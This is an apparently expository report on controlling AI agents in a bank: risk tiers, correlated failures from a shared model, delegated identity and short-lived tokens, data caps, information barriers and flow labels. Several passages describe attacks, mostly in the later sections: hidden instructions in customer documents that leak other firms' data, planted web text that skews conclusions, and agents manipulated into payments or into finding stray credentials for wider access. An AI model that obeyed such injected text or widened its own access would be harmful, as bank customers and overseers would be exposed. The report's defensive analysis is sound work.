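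A Profile makes two agents easier to compare, but the bank must still decide which combinations are acceptable and how to tier them. Hsu and colleagues present it as a working draft. They plan to test first whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words, and they have not yet piloted the Profile on real deployments. All three proposals lack evidence that agents with higher ratings have more or worse incidents. For now, a bank could reasonably use the four tiers to assign controls, add blast radius to the assessment, and adopt the Profile's list of changes that end an approval.

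### A read-only agent that can open every file

Suppose the bank gives its relationship managers a research agent that can search the accounts, tax documents and transactions of all 100,000 small-business customers, but cannot change a record or send a message. It is one of the most dangerous agents in the bank when rated by the data exposed to it, even though the actions it can take are among the safest.

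Under the four tiers, the agent looks like Tier 1 because it has the lowest authority and read-only access is itself one of the Tier 1 controls. The exposure dimension does not correct this low rating, because Szpruch and colleagues use "exposure" to mean the frequency and openness of the agent's interactions, not the breadth of its data. The danger appears only under impact and recoverability, since a leak could affect every customer and the bank could not take the information back.

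Hsu and colleagues discuss almost this case. They consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky than a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, if the two are judged only by their actions. They add that sensitive data can raise the risk materially, so the Profile records data sensitivity next to the autonomy tier. But they exclude leaks and theft through cyber weaknesses from the Profile's scope, and those would be a large part of a bank's concern here. Nagaraj and Lee's approach handles the case best, because the agent has an enormous blast radius and a leak is irreversible.

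Averaging the dimensions would hide the agent's high impact and poor recoverability. If the bank scored the agent from 1 to 5 and gave it 1 for authority, 2 each for agency and exposure, and 5 each for impact and poor recoverability, the average would be only 3. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) argue in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* that low scores elsewhere should not hide serious features, such as access to payments, security exposure or irreversible actions. Under this approach, the research agent should get at least Tier 3 controls unless the bank narrows what it can read. Narrowing access is probably better, because a manager who asks about one bakery rarely needs the other 99,999 files.

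### Why many agents can fail as one

Suppose a bank runs 50 agents, each with a 2% chance of a serious fault in any year. If the faults are independent, the bank can expect one faulty agent a year, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is about 1 in 20 million. If instead all 50 use the same language model and the fault lies in the model, the average is still one a year, but all 50 agents will have the fault together in one year out of 50, on average, and none will have it in the other years.

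Most real cases lie between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for them. If N agents each deviate from the right action with variance σ², and the average correlation between their deviations is ρ, the variance of the average deviation is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents have 55% of the variance of one agent, a hundred have 50.5%, and adding more never brings it below 50%.

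Ross and colleagues found a floor of about that size when they gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between the market price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left. Averaging across models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a supplier made no significant difference. However, seven models make only 21 pairs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate supplier effect.

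Similar behaviour is not always harmful. In the same team's simulated market, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The result reversed when every agent received the same commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower one. When only language models traded, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. For a bank, a false document in a shared database can therefore be as dangerous as a fault in a shared model.

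Nagaraj and Lee simulate the buffer an agent needs to cover its recoverable financial losses 99% of the time. A single agent needs $2,245. In a group of 256 agents, the buffer falls to $153 per agent if they are independent and $782 if they share a model, about five times as much. Nagaraj and Lee write that a group sharing a model earns essentially no credit for diversification. This overstates their result, because $782 is about a third of what a single agent needs. But a bank that treated agents sharing a model as independent would set aside only a fifth of the buffer it needed. The simulation assumes the correlation between agents, so these figures illustrate the effect of sharing a model but do not measure it.

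### Whether different models help

The obvious remedy is to use several models. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends this for a system in which 21 agents propose investment portfolios and another acts as chief investment officer, because if they all share a language model, their apparent variety could amount to "a single hidden bet". The paper also recommends adding ordinary optimisation programs that do not depend on the language model. The equivalent for the credit renewal would be a calculator that recomputes the firm's debt ratios. The calculator can fail too, but there is no reason to expect it to fail on the same files as the agent.

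Choosing models from different suppliers gives less protection against shared errors than one might expect. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite earlier findings that models from different suppliers pick the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. They then tested 38 models for a deeper similarity, measured by how much better two models' responses compress together than apart. Groups of five diverse models, chosen with this measure and answering by vote, gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The gain is modest, and it comes from question-and-answer tests, not from agents that use tools.

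It is also hard to say how much correlation is too much. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that estimated excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions. Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 old renewals wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about two or three. Sharing 30 would be strong evidence of a common weakness, unless something about those files, such as unreadable scans, explained the errors.

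A second model used as a safeguard would miss 30 of the first model's 50 mistakes, whatever the explanation for the overlap. The explanation starts to matter when the bank chooses a remedy, since adding a third model won't make the scans readable. The useful test is therefore to run the candidate models on the bank's own files and count the failures they share.

Agents can share a whole platform as well as a model. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the US bank BNY are building agents on one internal platform. A compromised tool or overly broad permissions on such a platform could affect every agent at once without appearing in any agent's own Profile. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate Profile for the platform that states the most any agent on it can do. If that claim fails, the Profile of every agent that relies on it becomes void. A bank should similarly use its register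 of agents to find everything that depends on each shared model or tool, and rate the model or tool on that basis.

### Agents that pass their checks and discriminate together

Shared errors can fall repeatedly on the same customers. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound firms. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one sound firm in 100,000, but if they use the same model and make the same errors, all five will refuse one in ten. *Monoculture Robust Learning (2026)* credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal analysis of such shared scoring, and Bommasani and colleagues (2022) with a measure of how often separate systems exclude the same people.

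De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, simulated a related problem inside one institution. Their 200 credit components assess two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. One group has short credit records, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each component multiplies the uncertainty about an applicant by its own level of caution and subtracts the result from its estimate as a penalty. It approves applicants whose final score is high enough.

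Suppose two applicants each have a true score of 0.50, and the pass mark is 0.30 (a figure invented for this example). The study sets uncertainty at 0.30 for applicants with long records and 0.65 for those with short ones. With caution at 0.3, the applicant with the long record gets a final score of 0.41 and the one with the short record gets 0.305, so both pass. With caution at 0.6, their scores fall to 0.32 and 0.11, and only the applicant with the long record gets credit.

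The local check requires a component to treat two applicants with the same final score the same way. Over 400 steps, the components became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, averaged over 20 repetitions. Every component still passed the check on every decision, because the unequal treatment happened earlier, when the component calculated the score.

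In a second version, a monitor tracked the gap across all 200 components. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the system reduced the authority of the top tenth of components and corrected the rest in proportion to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points. The monitor had immediate and accurate information about each applicant's group, which a real bank often lacks. The study also did not estimate what the corrections would cost the business.

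The components are simple decision rules, not language models, and the authors warn that the size of the effect will not carry over to real lending. They also built in both the unequal uncertainty and the rising caution. A more basic limit is that a single component with the same formula would also favour applicants with long records, and comparing its approval rates by group would reveal the discrimination. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a weak local check is inadequate than that large groups of agents pose a unique danger. The shared signal also makes all the components drift in the same direction, so none of them offsets the others.

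The credit renewal could go wrong in the same way if its agents learned to treat missing history as a reason for caution. Young firms would lose credit more often, even if every memo followed the policy and the agents treated identical files alike. To find this, the bank would need to compare renewal rates for young and established firms of similar quality, across every agent that affects the decision, because reading more memos would be a poor way to detect the pattern.

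## Whose identity and permissions an agent uses

The damage the renewal agent can do depends on how many credit lines it can change, which depends largely on the account it works under. When an employee opens a file, the bank's systems check the employee's identity and permissions. When an agent opens one, the systems also need to check whom it is acting for.

### Four ways to give an agent access

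Suppose the agent mixes up two customer numbers during a bakery's renewal and opens a dental practice's tax return. A week later, the bank wants to know what happened and how much worse it could have been.

The quickest setup is to let the agent use an officer's login. The log then shows that the officer opened the dentist's tax return, and nothing in it separates the agent's actions from the officer's. The mistake could have reached everything the officer can open, including several thousand customer files and the officer's email. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern and warns that shared logins do particular damage in financial transactions, where a bank must be able to prove who did what. An agent installed on the officer's laptop often has the same problem because it runs under the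 officer's local account.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, and several programs often share one. If the renewal agent uses the account that also runs the nightly reports, the log shows only that the account opened the file, and the bank has to work out from the timing which program did it. A mistake can also affect any data that any of those programs has ever needed, which could well include the records of all 100,000 customers.

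*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a live system that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The institution had no procedure for fitting an account to one agent's task, so service accounts with far too many permissions became the default. Reviewers then found access rights that no job could justify, and the auditors recorded a control failure although there had been no attack. This is a single deployment described by the people who built it, but the mechanism is plausible. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a purchasing agent on a reused account changes suppliers' bank details during a data "fix" and the finance system approves the changes automatically.

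Giving the agent its own identity makes the log much more useful, because it now records that the renewal agent opened the dentist's file. The log may still not show which renewal the agent was working on or for whom. The agent can also reach every file that any of its renewals might require, so a separate identity improves the record more than it limits the damage the agent can do. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommend in their guidance that every agent have a distinct identity, but they also warn that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments and still look legitimate in the logs.

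In the fourth arrangement, the agent has its own identity, and an officer or the business unit delegates permission to it for one task. The log can record that the renewal agent, in run 217, requested the dentist's file on behalf of a particular officer while renewing the bakery's credit line. It can also record that the system refused the request because the permission covered only the bakery. The refusal alerts the bank to the mix-up without exposing the dentist's tax return.

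### The intersection rule

Delegated permission should follow a simple rule. The agent may do something only if the person delegating may do it, the agent may do it, and the task needs it. In set notation, if D is what the delegating person may do, A is what the agent may do and T is what the task needs, then:

effective access = D ∩ A ∩ T

The table applies the rule to the bakery's renewal, with an officer who writes credit memos as the delegating person.

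| Permission | Officer | Agent | Task | Effective access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bakery's accounts and tax documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Save a draft credit memo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the dental practice's tax return | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Waive an account fee | Yes | No | No | No |
| Enter a new credit limit | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, the renewal needs a new limit. The agent is able to enter it, but the officer who writes the memo is not allowed to and so cannot delegate that right to the agent. The agent needs a second delegation for that step, from an employee who is allowed to enter limits. Otherwise, the bank would lose its separation of duties between writing the memo and entering the limit.

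The rule is harder to apply when no person starts the run. Most of the 400 daily renewals start automatically on a scheduled date. The head of small-business lending could be the delegating person for all of them, but a senior manager's access may be much too wide, or too narrow if managers at that level never open customer files. A better solution is probably a written mandate from the business unit that lists what scheduled renewals may do and names someone accountable for it. The mandate would take the officer's place in the formula.

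It can also be hard to decide what the task needs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to establish least privilege (access to no more than the task requires) when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable". The bakery's owner may turn out to have guaranteed the loan through a second company, whose accounts the agent now needs. The agent's request is poor evidence that it needs them, because hidden text in a customer's document could have prompted the request. The bank can instead take the list of related companies from its case-management system. This covers only the connections the bank already knows about, so an officer has to deal with the rest.

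### The confused deputy

The intersection rule addresses a problem in computer security that arises when a program has more permissions than the person it acts for. The programmer Norm Hardy named it the confused deputy in 1988. In his example, a compiler, which translates code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a system folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output to a file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

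A bank's agent can have the same problem. Suppose a trainee who may open only 50 customer files asks an agent with access to all 100,000 for a summary of the dental practice's cash flow. If the database checks only the agent's identity, the trainee gets the summary, and the log shows an agent reading a file it is allowed to read. If the database also checked the trainee's rights, it would refuse the request.

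Prompt injection creates a version of this problem that is harder to stop. Suppose a customer uploads accounts containing hidden instructions to include another firm's figures in the agent's reply. The customer has no rights inside the bank, but the agent is working for an officer who may open both files. Limiting the agent to the employee's permissions, which is enough in the trainee's case, would therefore not prevent the leak. To protect the other firm, the bank also has to limit the agent's access to what the current task requires.

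Even with all three limits in place, an agent can still misuse a permission it needs. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), written by experts from members of the European Financial Services Round Table, gives the example of a customer-service agent that someone manipulates into sending a large sum to an outside account, using the refund tool it needs for its job. EFR's remedy combines a specific refund permission with a separate program that blocks changed account numbers and amounts above a threshold.

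### Credentials that expire and stay out of the model's reach

A credential is whatever a program presents to prove it has access. Many agents start with an API key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who has it, often for months or years. NIST points out that these keys are frequently left unprotected in settings files and logs. They do not prove who is using them, and they usually give access to far more of a service than one task requires.

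The usual replacement is a token, a small digitally signed file that states what its holder may do and until when. OAuth 2.0, the most widely used standard for delegating access between programs, describes how to issue one. For the credit renewal, the process could work like this:

1. The case-management system opens the bakery's renewal and records the responsible officer.
2. The agent's orchestration layer proves its identity to the bank's token service. It can use SPIFFE, a standard that gives running programs cryptographic identities.
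3. The token service compares the rights of the officer, the agent and the task, and issues a token for what they have in common. The token works with one system and expires after ten minutes.
4. The language model asks for the bakery's account history in plain text. The orchestration layer attaches the token to the request and sends it.
5. The lending system checks the token, returns the history and logs the officer, the agent and the renewal.

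Short token lifetimes reduce the damage from theft, but a program can still copy many files before a token expires. At 20 files a second, it could copy 12,000 files with a stolen ten-minute token that covered every customer. If the same token were limited to the bakery, it would expose only one customer. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession also requires the sender to sign each request with a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

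In step 4, the language model never sees the token, so the token cannot leak from the model's input into a memo, a log or a message to another system, even if somebody has planted an instruction to reveal it. The bank also has to remove old passwords and keys from the folders the agent can search. NIST warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The agent should not ask staff for passwords either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent request more information from its user but includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive data.

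Hiding the token from the model forces its requests to pass through the orchestration layer, where the bank can check them, but the model can still request a harmful action that the token permits.

### Passing permission to a sub-agent

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. The renewal agent might ask a sub-agent to extract the figures from the bakery's tax documents. The easiest method is for the renewal agent to pass along its own token, but this would also let the sub-agent read the account history and save memos. The log would then record the sub-agent's actions as the renewal agent's.

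In a safer design, permissions can only shrink at each step. The sub-agent gets a new token that lets it read the tax documents for two minutes. The token also records the whole chain, from the officer through the renewal agent to the sub-agent. If an attacker uses hidden text in a tax document to take over the sub-agent, the attacker gains access to documents the customer supplied in the first place. According to NIST, a specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry this information along a chain of people and agents, but it is still in development.

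The chain matters for explaining decisions as well as for security. Guda and colleagues found that when one agent relied on another's output, the records no longer showed which agent had determined the credit outcome. US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the specific reasons, so the team had to record the messages between agents as well as each model's output.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may also work for several people in a single task. If the renewal agent handles files for two officers in one run, it could hold both officers' permissions at once and carry information from one officer's customers to the other's. Starting a separate run for each officer avoids this problem and takes little extra effort.

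### Ending access when the mandate ends

A mandate can end because the renewal is finished, the officer leaves, the bank retires the agent or somebody suspects an attack. A token that expires after ten minutes is almost enough to handle the first case. In the other cases the bank has to withdraw access early, which many types of token make difficult. A system can verify a signed token quickly because it doesn't have to contact the service that issued it, but for the same reason it may not learn that the token has been cancelled.

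If an officer's employment ends at 9:05 and the agent's token lasts all day, the agent can keep acting on that officer's authority until the evening. With a ten-minute token, it must stop by 9:15, provided that the token service checks the officer's status before issuing another. The bank can remove the remaining delay by making every system check every request with the token service. That adds 16,000 queries a day for the renewal agent alone, and all renewals stop whenever the token service fails. It seems sensible to reserve the extra query for actions such as changing a limit and to accept a few minutes' delay in ending read access.

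Cancelling an agent's token must also cancel any tokens it has passed to sub-agents. The agent's permanent identity needs its own end date, because an agent that remains on the list can always get a new token. Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across many systems, as one way to handle this. A bank could link each agent to its owner in the personnel system, so that when the owner leaves, the agent is suspended until somebody else takes responsibility. This would also stop renewals in progress, which is inconvenient but gives the department a reason to name a new owner quickly.

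Withdrawing access does nothing about information the agent has already copied into its memory, which needs separate limits on what it can keep.

### Why job roles fit agents badly

A job role is a convenient way to group the permissions a person needs over months. An agent's needs change from minute to minute, so a role gives it far more access than it needs for nearly all of the time it is working.

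Creating narrower roles soon becomes unmanageable. A bank with 30 use cases, each with six capabilities, in five regions would need up to 900 roles, and someone would have to review them all. There are three main alternatives, which a bank can combine.

Access by attribute replaces the list of roles with rules about properties of the user, the agent and the file. One rule might let the agent read a file if the firm's renewal is due within 30 days and the firm is in the delegating officer's region. A few rules can cover 100,000 customers, and access ends automatically when the renewal date passes. But the rules depend on accurate data. If a clerk enters the wrong renewal date, the agent loses a file it needs or keeps one it shouldn't have. Auditors also have a harder time seeing who can open which files, because access changes daily.

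Access by task is narrower, since the permission covers only one renewal. Somebody must define in advance what each kind of task needs and update the definition whenever the process changes. If the bank starts requiring an environmental report for some loans and forgets to update the definition, those renewals will fail. This method is poorly suited to open-ended work because nobody can list beforehand which files a research agent will need to answer a relationship manager's questions. Access by attribute is probably the better choice there.

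Under access by moment, or just-in-time access, the agent has no permanent permissions and obtains each one when it needs it. If an automatic check takes a quarter of a second, checking 40 tool calls adds ten seconds to a renewal, which hardly matters. Human approval takes much longer. If one renewal in ten needs an officer to grant extra access and each request takes three minutes, officers spend two hours a day on these requests. NIST also warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

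For the credit renewal, a bank could reasonably use a role to set the outer bounds of the agent's access, attributes to select the files that are due, and task permissions for the file under review. It would grant the right to change a credit limit only when the change is made. This takes more work to set up than a service account, and a small bank may not have the staff to maintain it. A small bank could start by applying these controls to the actions that are hardest to reverse and accept broader access for drafting.

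### What standards bodies have settled

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The concept paper by Booth and colleagues had appeared that month, and asked for comments on how to identify agents, delegate authority to them and trace their actions to a person. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has since published two posts on the subject, the second of which, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), came out on 27 October. It also plans to produce a practice guide and a laboratory demonstration using commercial products, which was still at the planning stage in November.

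On 15 September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers, but a bank's token service faces much the same threats.

There is broad agreement on the principles. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it, and EFR recommends an identity for each agent and permissions tied to a purpose. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) favours unique, short-lived identities. Established standards such as OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE already support much of this, so a bank has little reason to keep letting agents use employees' logins. However, the agreement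 comes mostly from long experience with stolen and overly broad credentials, and there is little measurement yet of how well the remedies work for agents.

The details are less settled. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to tie it to the person who approves an action. They also ask who may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. Standards for passing authority through a chain of agents are unfinished. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that the infrastructure for fine-grained access was "still maturing", and that users expected more of it than organisations had put in place. None of this work requires a bank to adopt a particular design.

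### Customers' own agents

NIST's project leaves out agents that come from untrusted outside sources. For example, the bakery's owner might use a personal agent to submit the accounts and accept the new limit. The bank did not build that agent and cannot choose its permissions or switch it off, so it needs evidence that the owner authorised the agent to accept a loan offer, and of the maximum amount it could accept.

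On 19 November 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore announced plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol to provide such evidence. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* that the protocol will help institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding which transactions to allow. The same three limits apply as inside the bank, but here the customer delegates to the agent and the bank has to verify that delegation from outside.

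Until such a protocol exists, some customers are giving agents their account logins. Chia Der Jiun, the authority's managing director, advised against this because there is "insufficient assurance of safety". Several large US banks have restricted or blocked outside agents. An agent using a customer's login creates the same problem as one using an officer's, because the bank's log records the customer as the user regardless of which of them acted.

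## Limits on the data an agent can read, combine, keep and send

Data-access guardrails are enforced limits on what an agent can read, combine, keep and send. The renewal agent needs permission to open the bakery's tax return, but that permission doesn't stop it from copying a figure into another firm's memo, storing it for months or sending it to somebody outside the bank.

Limits on an agent's data access must be enforced because an agent may use anything it can reach. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends blocking an agent's access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

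### Reading: rows, fields and search results

A customer database has a row for each firm and a field for each fact about it. When an agent handles a bakery's renewal, a row permission limits it to the bakery's row, and a field permission can hide the owner's home address, which the renewal doesn't need. Row permissions alone would be too weak in an example from EFR, in which an insurer's agent, in order to "improve reasoning", looks up medical records unrelated to the current claim, and the insurer ends up facing a discrimination lawsuit.

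Masking replaces a sensitive value with a stand-in, called a token. If the owner's name becomes "person 1" throughout, the agent can tell that the same person signed two documents without learning who it was. In Guda and colleagues' identity-checking system, a program extracted the required fields from each document, and a second step replaced identifying details with tokens before anything reached the language model. The key that linked tokens to people stayed inside the institution's systems.

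IMDA describes a stricter version at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent receives only reference codes for employees. Salaries and bank details stay in secure hardware, which does the calculations. The agent can't leak this data because it never receives it, but it could still request a wrong payment within its limits.

Documents need a different method, because agents usually find them through a search index that returns passages similar in meaning to the query. If the index covers all 100,000 small-business customers, a question about the bakery's flour costs may bring up a competitor's accounts. The search system has to drop forbidden passages before the model receives them, because the model may already have used the competitor's figures by the time someone checks the finished memo. The index also needs current permissions. If it updates overnight, a document that the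 bank restricts at noon stays searchable until the next morning.

### Why the number of files needs its own limit

An officer opens 8 customer files a day and the agent opens 400, so the same access right exposes far more data when an agent holds it. The officer would need 12,500 working days, or about 50 years, to open all 100,000 files. The agent would open them all in a year of normal work, and a program that copies 20 files a second would finish in under 90 minutes. Banks rarely had to limit how many files an officer could open, because an officer's working pace already limited the number.

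The bank can derive limits for the agent from the work it is supposed to do:

- **Per run:** a renewal needs the file of one customer and perhaps a few related companies, so the cap might be four customers.
- **Per hour:** 400 renewals over eight hours is 50 an hour, and a cap of 75 files leaves room for busy periods.
- **Per day:** a cap of 500 customers covers the renewals and some related companies.

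The hourly cap also limits how many files can be exposed before the bank notices a problem. The maximum is the cap multiplied by the number of hours until detection. If detection takes two hours, a cap of 75 files an hour limits the exposure to 150 files, while all 100,000 could be exposed without it. The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with a cap of 75 each could open 750 files an hour.

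A daily cap on files does little to stop an attacker who steals slowly. Someone who takes 100 extra files a day stays within the limit and collects 25,000 in a working year. The bank therefore also needs the rule that the agent may open only files due for renewal. It should limit the amount of data per request as well, since one "file" might contain ten years of transactions.

### Combining: information barriers and purpose limits

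Banks have long kept some departments from sharing what they know. If corporate finance staff are advising on a secret takeover, the bank's traders must not hear of it, and its lenders usually shouldn't either. The separate systems and rules that stop information from passing between these departments are called an information barrier. An agent that serves departments on both sides can carry information across the barrier without any employee talking to another.

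An agent can also infer a secret from records that look harmless on their own. A legal invoice, a few travel bookings and a new shared folder may together reveal which company is about to be sold. A system that checks permissions one record at a time won't detect this. The safest arrangement is probably a separate agent on each side of the information barrier, with its own search index and memory. IMDA similarly suggests building agents around functional boundaries, such as keeping the IT helpdesk apart from personnel services.

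Purpose limits apply within a department too. The bank holds the bakery's account history for payments and lending, and a marketing agent might use the same history to sell the owner insurance. To prevent this, the bank can attach permitted purposes to each type of record and compare them with the purpose of the agent's run. Like the list of related companies, that purpose has to come from the case-management system, not the agent.

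### Keeping: memory, logs and caches

According to IMDA, an agent is riskier if it can access sensitive data and store it across sessions. If the renewal agent stores a note that a dental practice was behind on its taxes, the note may appear in another customer's renewal months later, after the agent has lost access to the practice's file. Keeping a separate memory for each customer, with an expiry date on every entry, would prevent most such leaks. A software fault can still break the separation, and EFR gives the example of a flaw in a memory library that exposes other customers' sessions.

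An agent's memory can distort its decisions even when no data leaks. If a credit agent stores its past refusals and compares new applicants with them, its decisions may follow ever narrower patterns. EFR recommends separating the agent's observations from entries that may influence decisions. Only trusted sources should be able to write the latter, and the bank should record where each entry came from.

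Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's case studies, gave its public-facing agent its own memory, filled with a selected dataset. This is sensible, but the company's internal agents select the data. A bank would want a fixed rule or a person to decide which data the public-facing agent receives.

A bank needs detailed logs to investigate mistakes, but a log with the full text of every tool call is a second copy of the customer files, and often more people can read it than the originals. The log can instead hold a reference to each document and its version, while the full text stays in a restricted store. The bank can't delete everything after each run. Guda and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months.

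Stored copies can also go out of date. In the same deployment, the compliance team dropped an identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy had to be approved before it entered the agent's document store. Meanwhile, the agent kept applying the old policy, and customers went through checks they no longer needed. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's monitoring had missed.

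### Sending: destinations, outbound checks and the model provider

The renewal agent needs to reach only a few destinations, such as the lending system and the customer's registered address. The bank can list these and have its network block everything else. Some outbound channels are easy to overlook, such as web searches, which send the query to an outside company, and web addresses, which can contain customer data.

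Many outbound checks scan messages for account numbers or similar patterns. They would miss a sentence telling a competitor that the bakery on Mill Street is about to default. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a check that doesn't depend on wording. A program outside the language model tracks which records the agent has read and classifies each recipient as trusted, untrusted or unknown. The program can catch a paraphrase because it has a record that the agent read the bakery's file before writing the message. If the recipient is unknown, sensitive records have to pass a further check before the agent can send them.

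If the language model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier receives whatever the agent reads, even before the agent sends anything to anyone else. Guda and colleagues found the connection to the model the hardest to control, because an outside company often runs the model, sometimes in another country. A bank can mask the data first, agree with the supplier on where it processes the data and whether it may keep them, or run a model with downloadable weights on the bank's own machines. The last option removes the outside recipient, but the bank must then secure and maintain the model itself.

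### Labels that follow the data

Permissions apply to a file, but the agent produces new text from many files. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything derived from it. With only two labels, public and secret, anything that draws on a secret source becomes secret. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use a more precise label that lists who may read the data. Text derived from two sources may go only to people on both lists:

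readers(output) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)

Suppose a building firm's credit line is due for renewal while the bank's corporate finance department secretly advises a company that wants to buy the firm. The AI agent handling the renewal has access to the takeover file by mistake.

| Step | Who may read the source | Who may read the agent's output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the firm's accounts | The firm, loan officer, credit manager, compliance | The firm, loan officer, credit manager, compliance |
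| Agent reads the internal lending policy | All bank staff | Loan officer, credit manager, compliance |
| Agent reads the takeover file | Deal team, compliance | Compliance |
| Agent drafts the credit memo | No new source | Compliance |

When the agent tries to save the memo in the loan officer's folder, a program finds that the officer is not on the list of permitted readers and blocks the request. It does so even if the memo never mentions the takeover, because an unexplained recommendation to lend less could reveal it.

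Nobody can yet reliably trace which inputs shaped a model's output, so *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that the output has to carry the labels of them all. The memo would therefore carry the takeover file's label even if the file had no effect on it. Over a long run, nearly everything acquires every restriction, a problem called label explosion. If the agent read the bakery's accounts and then the dentist's in one session, neither client could read the combined output, so the agent couldn't write to either of them. Starting a fresh run for each renewal avoids this.

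Another remedy keeps documents out of the main model's input. The orchestration layer stores a document under a name such as "file A", and the main model can pass the name to a tool without seeing the contents. A separate model with no tools reads any document that needs interpretation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information each source contributed, but this is still a research proposal.

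The labels also block some messages the bank wants to send. In the example, the firm may not read anything the agent writes after opening the internal lending policy, including the letter about the firm's new limit. The bank could use a fixed template with space only for the approved limit and the date, and let an officer release the completed letter. Kolluri and colleagues also prefer approving individual releases to permanently lowering a document's label, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

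Some designs allow a message if every recipient may read the data, or if only trusted material influenced the decision to send it. *Flowsh* (2026) explains that the second condition lets data go to unauthorised readers, but only when no attacker could have caused the release. That condition is too lenient for takeover information, because an agent's own mistake breaches the information barrier as badly as an attack does.

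Labels work best as a backstop. The simplest way to protect the takeover information is to deny the renewal agent access to the file, and labels then catch cases where someone set the access wrongly. Labels also need to stay attached to anything the agent stores in memory, a problem that *SPA* (2026) addresses for agents that persist between requests.

### Why prompt injection is hard to stop

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to follow the marks, but the model may still treat a sentence in a customer's document as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to get text to the agent, which every customer who uploads accounts has.

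An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent has private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel at the same time. The attacker reaches the agent through the untrusted text and gets the data out of the bank through the outbound channel. The renewal agent needs the customer's file and the customer's documents to do its job, so the bank has to restrict the outbound channel. It could let the agent that reads the documents save only a draft memo, and have an ordinary program send the letter.

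Blocking the agent's outbound channel prevents data theft but not manipulation of the agent's output. EFR describes a competitor who plants text on a public website so that an insurer's market-analysis agent reports false conclusions. A customer could similarly try to influence the recommendation in a credit memo without any data leaving the bank.

Labels can also help here if they track trust as well as secrecy. Anything derived from an untrusted source is then labelled untrusted, and the system blocks consequential actions based on it. Kolluri and colleagues write that such rules rule out prompt injection by design if the labels and policies are right. In the credit renewal, however, strict rules would block almost every limit change, because the decision has to depend on accounts that the customer supplied. An officer would first have to check the extracted figures and mark them as trusted.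 The guarantee against prompt injection would then depend on how carefully the officer checks, and it would not ensure that the accounts are honest.

### How well defences have worked in tests

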